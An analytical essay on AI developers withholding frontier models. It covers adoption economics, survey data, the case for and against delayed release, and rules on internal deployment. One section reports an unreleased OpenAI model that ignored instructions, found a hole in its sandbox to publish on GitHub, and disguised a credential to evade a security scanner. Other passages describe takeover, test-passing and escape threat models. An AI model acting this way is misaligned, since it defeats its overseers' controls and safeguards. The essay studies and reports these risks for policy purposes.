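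Employment figures are even weaker evidence of how far a developer's internal model is ahead of released models. A model that only its developer can use can't replace a customer's employees, so employment is likely to look stable whether the lead is small or large. Suppose an analyst thinks stable figures are 90% likely if the lead is a month and 85% likely if it is a year. If the analyst initially gave the year-long lead a 20% chance, stable figures would lower that only to 19%. A developer that stopped hiring researchers while its research sped up would look more suspicious, but it could hide this by moving staff to other projects.

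If public models visibly do a quarter of the work in some industry, outsiders can infer that developers have models at least that good. But developers could also have highly capable models while economic figures are weak. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators and warns that they may change only long after dangerous abilities exist.

Outsiders can learn more from sales after a release. If a company launches a model after a long hold and its sales suddenly rise fivefold, the model was probably well ahead of what the company had been selling. Even then, outsiders would have to check whether a price cut or a new data centre contributed to the rise.

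## Waiting for better models and the ordinary pace of adoption

AI's effects can come late even if developers sell every model they have. A developer may not turn today's model into a good product if it expects the next model to make that work unnecessary, and customers may put off an expensive installation for the same reason. Many firms would be slow to change even if they knew no better model was coming.

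### Unfinished products

A model often needs extra software before a firm can use it for a particular job. To process insurance claims, for example, it may need a program that gives it the right documents, checks its answers and passes unusual cases to a person. Suppose a developer could build this program in six months for $30 million, then earn $10 million a month from it until a new model makes it unnecessary. If that model arrives eight months after development starts, the developer earns $20 million and loses $10 million overall. If it arrives after a year, the developer makes a profit of $30 million.

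Faster progress gives developers less reason to finish their products. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, so a six-month project built around it could have been out of date before it launched. Some product work keeps its value, such as connecting a model to the customer's databases and recording its decisions for auditors, because a better model will still need both. Outside software companies can do the remaining product work, but it could become out of date just as quickly, and the developer may also copy their product. Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case, as it has skipped products altogether.

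If a developer skips this work, customers can still buy the model but get less out of it, so the delay won't show up in release dates.

### The economics of waiting

Economists studied this kind of delay long before modern AI. Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1976, reprinted in 1983) that a firm's decision to adopt a technology depends heavily on what it expects to come next, so a firm that looks irrationally slow may be expecting something better. Weiss (1994) tested this argument in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* and found support for it. David points out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that a government can slow adoption by speeding up innovation, because firms fear that whatever they buy will soon be obsolete.

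Such delays can last for decades. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of US steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) uses this case to introduce a survey of economic models of delay. In some models, firms wait for the technology to improve, which the economist Ulrich Doraszelski thinks may explain the delay in steel. In others, each firm wants a competitor to go first so it can learn from the competitor's experience.

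Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modelled a firm that faces a series of innovations without knowing when each will arrive or how profitable it will be. The firm can buy every version, buy the first and keep it, skip the first and buy the second, or wait for the second to arrive and then buy the first. In their model, a firm that adopts early also learns, so it gets more out of later versions.

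### Install now or wait a year

Suppose an insurer can install an AI system today that saves it $2 million a year. A year from now, a better system will save $4 million a year and cost a third as much to install. The insurer plans four years ahead and values a dollar the same in every year. The table shows its total savings after installation costs.

| Cost of installing today's system | Install now and keep it | Install now, replace it in a year | Wait a year |
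|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $2 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | $5 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $12 million | $11.5 million |
| $0.3 million | $7.7 million | $13.6 million | $11.9 million |

An insurer that can replace today's system should install it now if installation costs less than the $2 million saved in the first year, and wait if it costs more.

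If the insurer can't replace the system later, it should wait even when installation costs only $0.3 million, because adopting now would gain it one year of the worse system but lose it three years of the better one. Similarly, Hoppe reports from research on adoption that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a more valuable technology than the usual profit calculation would require. The reason to wait therefore disappears only if adoption is both cheap and reversible.

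Learning or competition can also justify installing now. If a year of practice with today's system made the next one worth an extra $1.5 million, the insurer should install now even at a cost of $3 million. So should an insurer that would otherwise lose $1.5 million of business to a faster rival. In *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty*, Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos (2015) found that adopting every version always beats skipping or delaying one in their model of two competing firms, but not always in their model of a firm without a rival.

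The incentive to wait also tends to fade as systems improve and become cheaper to install. Suppose installing today's system costs the insurer $3 million, while next year's will cost $1 million and save $4 million in its first year. Next year, the insurer should install that system even if it expects a better one the year after, because the first year's savings will exceed the installation cost.

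A firm can cancel a chatbot subscription within a month or so, but reorganising a whole claims department is expensive, and the firm can't easily rehire the people it let go. We should therefore expect many firms to try AI long before they reorganise around it.

News of an unreleased model might also lead customers to wait. Hoppe describes an economic model by Balcer and Lippman in which the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the technology already on sale. A developer that announces an AI model it won't sell could therefore reduce sales of its current ones. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after it announced Mythos Preview, so the effect there was probably small.

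Customers lose little when a developer withholds a model they would have skipped anyway, but they lose more if using it would have taught them how to work with its successor.

### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

Slow integration could make AI's economic value arrive in a jump. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made this argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects developers to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software as its colleagues, and works on a project alone for weeks. It would need much less of the tedious integration work that earlier models require, such as changing workflows and building new infrastructure. If it arrives before firms have finished integrating those models, they could go from using little AI to automating many jobs in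 a short time. Aschenbrenner considers this "sonic boom" effect plausible but not certain.

Suppose 100 firms would each save $2 million a year with AI, and installation costs $1 million for the first firm, $2 million for the second, and so on up to $100 million. If a firm adopts only when one year of savings covers the cost, two firms adopt. If installation costs halve each year, the number rises to four, then eight, then 16. But if a drop-in worker cuts every firm's cost by 95% at once, the number jumps from two to 40.

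Adoption since 2024 fits the first half of this argument, because firms have been slow to integrate the models they can buy. The share of US businesses using AI has grown without a jump so far, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote work only by 2027, so steady growth until now doesn't refute the prediction.

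It is less clear that slow integration holds current models back. Early in 2026, the podcaster Patel told Anthropic's chief executive that "diffusion is cope" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the reorganisation that makes it productive. Patel argued that AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm that has vetted one copy can deploy a thousand more. Since firms still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, he concluded that the models must lack something people have. He still hired people for simple text tasks because a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job and then not improve with feedback the way an employee would.

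Amodei replied that diffusion is "extremely fast, but not instant". Claude Code is easy to set up, yet individual developers and startups adopt such products many months before large companies do. Large companies have to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and their leaders have to persuade the managers below them that the expense is worthwhile.

Patel's comparison with hiring is a good one, because new employees also need contracts and security permissions. But firms have had a long time to develop routines for hiring people, and they know whom to hold responsible when an employee makes a mistake. They would have to work out much of this for AI. Both explanations are probably partly right. A drop-in worker without the current models' shortcomings could spread quickly if those shortcomings are the main obstacle, but it would still have to wait for approval if the main obstacle is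 firms' procedures.

Amodei expected AI to spread quickly, but not all at once. He thought very powerful AI might be a year or two away, but trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two after that, or conceivably five. He suggested that even with such a system, a company's sales might grow three to ten times a year. That would be extraordinary for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but most of the technology's effects would still come a year or more after the technology itself.

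### Organisations and institutions as the limit

On another view, organisations determine how fast AI is adopted, almost regardless of what developers release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is less like a separate, superintelligent species than like electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy. They expect its use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind invention.

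In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as a problem to work on. Regulators could change how they approve drugs, for instance, and computer simulations might replace some of the testing.

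They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right about both points, delaying a release by a few months makes little difference, much as in the slow-adoption version of the earlier example with three release policies.

People who expect superintelligence soon object that it could get around these obstacles by designing better trials, running the organisations itself, or inventing treatments that need less testing. Amodei shares much of their optimism but says that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone and that polio survives in remote places 50 years after a vaccine became available. A superintelligence could shorten some of these steps, but today's adoption figures can't show by how much, because they come from firms using much weaker systems.

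Current figures fit the view that firms' circumstances matter a lot. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates for early May 2026 of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. All these firms could buy the same public models, so the withholding of models can't explain the difference. The difference could still reflect how useful the models are to each sector, since a software firm has more work for a coding agent than a shoe shop does.

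### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the most regular data. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and each business answers every twelve weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six rounds at a time and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the figure was 21% to 24%, depending on size.

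Long-run comparisons are difficult because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share of businesses saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. It then asked about AI in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, though it still means ordinary AI. Some businesses may answer the new wording differently.

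Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a detailed supplement to the Census survey, and TechInformed compares results from two more surveys.

| What the survey measures | Result |
|---|---|
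| US businesses that use AI, late 2025 (Census) | 18% |
| The same, counting each business by its number of employees | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms that use AI, according to executives in four countries | 69% |
| Share of the US labour force at firms that use AI (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |

Most US businesses are small, so a survey that counts every business equally gives a lower figure than one that counts employees. But this can't explain the gap between 32% and 78%, because both figures account for firm size. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's other explanations include differences in question wording, in how much use counts as adoption, and in whether respondents know what their colleagues do. Some people may also say yes because it sounds better.

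The surveys are more consistent in showing that firms make limited use of AI. In the Census supplement, 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. This fits the prediction of the adopt-or-wait example, in which firms buy cheap subscriptions and put off costly reorganisation. We would also expect limited use if firms were slow for other reasons, or if the models weren't yet useful for most of their work.

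### Employment and revenue

Few firms think AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about AI's effect on a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later, the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. There was no sign of a growing effect, although AI use had become much more common.

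The question counts firms rather than jobs, so a large employer that cut 10,000 jobs would barely affect the result. A firm that decided not to replace someone who left might also answer "no change". The second round ended in February 2026, before companies released the year's strongest models.

In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, they predicted on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees at such firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. These are all small changes, with the predicted productivity gain amounting to less than half a percent a year.

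Revenue has grown far faster than the number of users. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown roughly tenfold each year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, which is about seven times the level at the end of 2025. In nearly the same period, the share of US businesses using AI grew by only about two-fifths. Much of Anthropic's growth therefore probably came from customers using its models more heavily, though new customers abroad and people switching from competitors must have helped.

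### How much of the distance comes from each cause

Withholding models probably accounts for only a small part of the current gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy. In 2026 the public waited 15 weeks for most of Mythos Preview's abilities. The share of US businesses using AI was growing by about 0.7 percentage points a month. If customers had received every model 15 weeks earlier, and adoption had run 15 weeks ahead as a result, that share would have been about 27% in early October instead of 24.6%.

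The difference in revenue would be larger. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter, so at that pace a 15-week head start would have raised them by about half. If OpenAI's sales had risen by the same percentage, the two companies' combined revenue would have been about 0.15% of world output instead of 0.1%. These estimates are probably too high, because adoption also depends on how much time firms have had to learn to use AI.

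It's harder to say how much customers are waiting for better models. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI and 20% to 23% expected to within six months. So only about 3% of businesses seem to have been planning to start soon. Such plans have been fairly reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June 2025 matched what firms had expected at the start of that year. Businesses that neither used AI nor planned to start soon may be waiting for better models, but many may just see no use for AI.

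The executives' forecasts suggest that few large firms are waiting for transformative models. An executive who postponed a project because they expected the next model to transform the business should predict a gain much larger than 1.4% in three years. Waiting may still matter for some expensive projects, and executives may have become more optimistic since the survey. For now, slow diffusion and the models' shortcomings look like the main causes of delay. This could change if AI research speeds up a lot, since the same delay would then matter more.

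To separate these causes, researchers could start by asking firms why they haven't adopted AI or reorganised around it. The Census survey, which already covers 15 business functions, could add an answer such as "we expect a better system soon". Because it returns to the same businesses, it could also show whether those that gave this answer bought the next model when it came out. Sales records would also help, because if customers are waiting, orders for large installations should fall after a developer announces a new model, while monthly subscriptions should hardly change.

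Slow diffusion would show up as a long delay between buying a model and changing how people work. Firms could record how long they spent on legal checks, security reviews and retraining. To measure the models' shortcomings, they could give a model and an employee the same ordinary work, with the same files and permissions, and compare the results. If the model did badly even then, faster procedures wouldn't help much.

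The most direct test of withholding would compare the output of organisations that had early access to a model with that of similar organisations that had to wait. Around 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic chose them for defensive security work, though, so researchers would learn more about fixing software than about running an insurer or a shop.

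## Whether public release should be delayed, and which rules would change the choice

Customers have lost fairly little so far when companies have withheld models, so the argument over whether companies should delay public release is mostly about safety and power.

### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, which gives only its author's views, tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The main worry is a takeover, either by an AI with goals nobody intended or by a few people whose AI obeys only them.

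Suppose a company lets a model with hidden goals run most of its research. The model could build those goals into its successor months before the company considers selling either model. A safety test before release might then come too late. A successor that could take over might also be able to pass the test by behaving well, or to influence the people who decide on its release. It might escape, or someone might steal it. Even if the company had doubts, competition would push it to sell such a useful model.

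The essay also argues that long delays leave governments and the public with a poor idea of what AI can do, so they react too late. Public release spreads power more widely by giving many people access to the best models, and it lets outsiders use those models for safety research and for working out what is true. According to the essay, sharing a model with only a few chosen partners would probably miss most of these benefits.

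The argument about where the danger starts is stronger than the arguments about the benefits of release. The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it, even though one of the models involved had never been on sale. A company can therefore warn the public about a model without selling it. Release also spreads power only while customers keep their access. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for almost three weeks and could do nothing about it.

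According to the essay, delay probably does reduce misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because release also lets more defenders use the model and shows everyone what the risks are. Over longer periods, delay would probably do harm. If the worst weapons come from technology that a superintelligence invents, how well society handled the whole transition will matter more than whether it had patched its software in 2026.

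The essay also concedes that release helps other developers do research, which brings superintelligence closer and shrinks the leader's lead. It calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Blocking requests about frontier AI development, as Anthropic has tried to do, might reduce the problem.

Finally, delaying public release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The essay describes this as plausible, but asks people who support delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

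### The case for delay

The best argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to fix security flaws. Suppose partners with early access fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws in widely used software each week. After 15 weeks, about 21% of the flaws are left. If a rival sells an equally good model after five weeks, attackers can use that model while 59% of the flaws are left. Waiting another 15 weeks would reduce the share only from 21% to 4%, so most of the benefit comes in the first few months.

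This works well for software because one company can send a fix to millions of computers, but less well for biology, where defenders may need new vaccines or better ventilation. The essay points out that refusing dangerous biology requests hurts defenders less than refusing cybersecurity requests does. A company might therefore be able to release a model with strict limits on biology instead of holding it back entirely.

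Delay also keeps the model from competitors. This is good for the company, but it's good for everyone else only if the company uses its longer lead to be careful. A developer three months ahead could spend those months on safety without falling behind, or spend them training the next model, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it was doing.

The same problem affects alignment work. Suppose researchers need six months to check a model properly, and the company trains a new one every three months. If it delays each release by six months, customers get checked models. Meanwhile, staff use models one or two generations newer that nobody has finished checking, which exposes the company's own systems to the models it understands least.

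### What OpenAI found during limited internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures of this kind in an unreleased model that works for very long periods without help. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed.

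In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model was working on a public benchmark, and it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its work. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private answers and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

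OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity and restored limited access. Over the next several weeks, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

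Delaying public release would have prevented none of these failures, because they all happened before any customer had the model. OpenAI had also limited internal use, and this helped because, with fewer people using the model and someone watching it, the company could stop and fix the problems. But OpenAI was judging its own work, and one day later it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Limiting use makes accidents less likely, but they can still happen.

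The benchmark entry also helped competitors, which shows that a company can keep a model off the market and still reveal some of its ideas. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method. Several later records built on it, as did an entry by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model.

### Weighing the arguments

The two sides are partly worried about different disasters, which makes their arguments hard to compare. Suppose a three-month delay lowers the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a thousand. That saves 1,000 lives on average. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, the delay does more harm than good once it raises the chance of a takeover by more than one in 8 million.

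Nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover that precisely, or even be sure whether delay raises or lowers it. By the same calculation, delay could justify large losses in sales and public understanding if it gave a careful company slightly more time to solve alignment. People who care mostly about extinction will therefore base their view on guesses about how delay affects the race, with weaker evidence than people who care mostly about attacks this year.

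Company statements don't settle much either. Altman's wish to put the technology in everyone's hands is compatible with a long delay unless he gives a date. OpenAI could give everyone a year-old model while its staff used a much better one.

Anthropic's statement that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe supports the essay's main point. But selling the model could be more dangerous, since release adds customers who may misuse it. Anthropic could therefore believe its own statement and still have good reason to withhold Mythos Preview.

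The case for delaying release is most convincing when defenders have a specific task, such as fixing software, and can finish most of it in a few months. It is weaker when the worry is that the company can't control the model, because delay doesn't limit internal use and makes a later, more sudden release more likely.

### How rules tied to release favour internal use

A rule that applies only at release gives a company a reason to keep its model inside. In terms of the earlier inequality, the company now releases if

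R + F + U > Δp × V + H + C

where C is any cost of complying with the rules that the company avoids by not releasing.

Suppose the gains from release are worth $20 billion and the losses $19 billion, so the company would release the model. If a new rule requires tests and waiting before any release, and these cost $2 billion, the company does better by holding the model and using it for research. If the same rule applied before staff could use the model, the company would pay the $2 billion either way, so C would be zero and release would again be the better choice.

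The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, has this flaw. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that it would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials have to know whom to ask, and the bill would enforce this requirement mainly by banning the release of models whose developers don't cooperate. A company that never released its model could ignore the request for years unless an employee reported it.

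*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a similar concern about making developers liable for substantial harm, since customers cause much of that harm after a release. But a well-written law could also make a company pay for harm its unreleased agents do to outsiders, such as breaking into their computers.

C is small if the rule requires only paperwork. The essay lists California's SB 53 among the laws that might delay release, but companies can meet its release requirements by adding information to the system cards they already publish, and they can publish it on launch day. Those requirements are unlikely to make a company hold back a product worth billions.

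### What the law requires now

The three most relevant laws are California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later; and the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The table compares their main requirements for the largest developers. The European column includes the Code of Practice, which applies to companies that have signed it, and follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the law.

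| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the time of release | Publish a report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | Evaluate and reduce serious risks, and give regulators a detailed report on the model |
| For internal use | Publish a general plan for managing the risks, and send the state confidential summaries about every three months | The same | Probably assess and reduce the risks, but give regulators only a general description of the process |
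| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report, even if the model is unreleased |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | None specific to internal models |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Outside Kwon and Casper's comparison |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a model as deployed once its developer lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. A limited release to partners therefore seems to count, unless they get the model mainly to evaluate it. Internal use doesn't count, so Anthropic didn't have to publish a report on Model 2 when its staff were using it heavily in August. The company would have had to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, but the state must keep such summaries confidential.

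Lawmakers removed risk assessments for internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements as one of their final changes, according to a California Legislature analysis. This protects trade secrets and may stop rivals from racing to match a model they have just read about. It also prevents the public from seeing the assessments that matter most when a company stops releasing models.

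A company must review its safeguards for an unreleased model when it plans to use the model "extensively internally", but neither state defines that phrase. It might cover a thousand staff members using the model for an hour each, or one team running it day and night. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal models change constantly. A company could assess a model in January, then give it new training and tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, and the company would decide for itself whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose.

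New York could address this. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and consider additional reporting. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires a company to get the office's agreement before moving to a different reporting schedule, whereas in California the company can choose any reasonable schedule and tell the state. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that registration has opened and that a new team will work on enforcing New York's law.

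New York's first version was much more closely tied to release. It banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly outside audit. Lawmakers dropped both in March 2026. The ban could have stopped a dangerous launch, but a company could have kept using the same model for its own research. The state might have learned more from the audit about what happened inside the company.

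Penalties in both states are low compared with what Anthropic earns, which is about $1 million every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The European law may cover more internal use than it first appears to. It regulates AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market, but an explanatory passage treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The law would therefore probably cover an unreleased model that runs its developer's coding agents. It exempts systems built only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption covers research aimed at commercial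 products. These boundaries were still untested when they wrote, and a company that used the model only in its American offices might argue that the law doesn't apply.

### The gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed

SB 53 can miss incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the break-in triggered no disclosure rule, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

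In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had previously opposed, to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of these incidents covers only conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose that outsider's confidential information. This would include another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not a model secretly sabotaging its own developer's research.

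California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists a new system of independent AI audits among its main takeaways, but no change to SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) said that California would still need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

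### Disclosing internal deployments

The simplest reform would make companies disclose when they start using a new model internally, what it can do, and what they use it for. This would reduce the benefit of secrecy, because investors, officials and rivals would know when a company had a much better model in-house. METR recommends that developers at least publish their policies for models used internally and disclose dangerous abilities, though it accepts that some details should stay secret for security.

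A developer might respond by reporting as little as possible. It could describe heavy use as testing, or split one model into several versions that each seem unimportant. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would find this hard to check. They could more easily check how much compute the company has used to run the model, although using more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

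Public disclosure could also make the race worse, because a rival that learns it is six months behind may cut corners to catch up. One compromise would be to tell the government immediately and the public after three months. Officials in other states might also need the information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

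### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its staff. They could compare what the company reports with what its models do. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

Evaluators make a company more likely to get caught breaking its rules. Suppose a company gains $100 million by skipping a safeguard. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than $1 billion for the company to lose money on average. If evaluators raise the chance to 90%, a fine of about $111 million is enough. But at California's maximum of $1 million per violation, skipping the safeguard pays even if the company is certain to get caught. Damage to its reputation might deter it more, if the evaluators can publish what they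 find.

A developer could respond by choosing friendly evaluators or keeping its most sensitive project away from them. It could also insist on removing important evidence from their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. Government evaluators would depend less on the company's goodwill, but they need money and expertise. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and to let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

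### Release before internal research use

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests in a footnote that companies should release a model before using it for their own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. This would remove the main competitive reason for holding a model back, because a company that did so would lose sales without gaining a research lead.

The rule would need an exception for testing, since OpenAI learned a lot from watching a few staff use its long-running model. The essay recommends that companies first try models in settings where mistakes matter less than in AI research. For example, staff could use a new model to plan meetings or analyse old data before the company gives it access to the code that trains its successor.

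Developers could get around the rule by releasing the model at a price nobody would pay, or with such tight limits that customers could hardly use it. They could also call every new version an experiment and do a lot of research while "testing" it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a minimum amount of public access and a maximum amount of testing.

The rule also gives companies a reason to release dangerous models too early. Suppose a model would speed up research a lot but could help someone make a biological weapon. The company can use the model for research only after selling it, so the company may persuade itself that its safeguards are good enough. But it would also have a much stronger reason to build good safeguards quickly. According to the essay, a model too dangerous to use or release may be too dangerous to train.

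### Giving rival researchers access

A less drastic proposal would require any company that uses a model internally to give researchers at rival companies access to it. Holding the model back from customers would then no longer give its developer a research advantage, because rivals would have the same research tools. The developer could still delay public release while defenders fixed their software.

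A sharing rule might lead companies to invest less in automating AI research. Suppose a research model costs $5 billion to build and would be worth $8 billion to a company that had it alone, but only $3 billion if rivals could use it too. The company would build it today, but under the rule it would do so only if it could also earn more than $2 billion by selling it to customers. Coding models sell very well, so many companies would probably still build them.

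In the short term, sharing could speed up the race. In the earlier example, access to a new model raises a rival's research speed from 1.5 to 3, which would cut a three-month lead to six weeks. More companies would be close to the frontier, so they would find it harder to agree on a slowdown, and the leader would have less time to be careful. Each additional company with access is also another place where someone could misuse the model or steal its answers.

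A developer could respond by serving rivals a weaker version, charging them too much, or letting only a small secret team use the best model. Checking for this would still be easier than inspecting all of a company's research, because an evaluator would mainly need to confirm that staff and rivals get the same model on similar terms. Rivals would also have a good reason to look for safety problems in each other's models, and might find some the developer missed.

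### Limits on internal use and development

The most direct way to deal with dangers inside a company is to limit what the company may train or run. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It points out that training is harder to undo than release or internal use. A company can stop selling or using a model, but somebody can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

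Kwon and Casper mention that a regulator could cap how much compute a company uses to run models that haven't passed the required tests. OpenAI's researchers use roughly 2% to 7% of its compute to run AI for their own work, by the earlier estimate. A cap of 1% might let them test a new model while forcing them to do most of their research with older ones. The cap would have to cover all such models together, or a company could run ten versions of the same model, each with its own 1%.

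This would make an untested model much less valuable to its developer. It would also give the developer a reason to finish its safety tests quickly, and perhaps to design tests that are easy to pass, so outside evaluators would have to set the tests or at least check them.

Limits on training go further, because they delay the next model for staff as well as customers. A developer that can't train larger models would put more effort into getting better results from the same compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over three years a developer could train a model under a fixed cap that would have needed ten times as much compute when the cap was set. Regulators would have to lower the cap over time or limit abilities directly, and abilities are harder to measure than compute.

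Companies would also have a reason to train as much as possible before a limit took effect. Afterwards, each would want to know that its rivals were obeying it, because a company that slowed down alone would give up its lead. If every leading developer were under the same limit, each would lose much less by waiting. This is why Amodei and Pachocki want shared standards, and why Bessent's doubt about China is a serious objection. An American limit could still slow the race between American companies, but it would have to be loose or short enough that they didn't expect to lose their lead to China.
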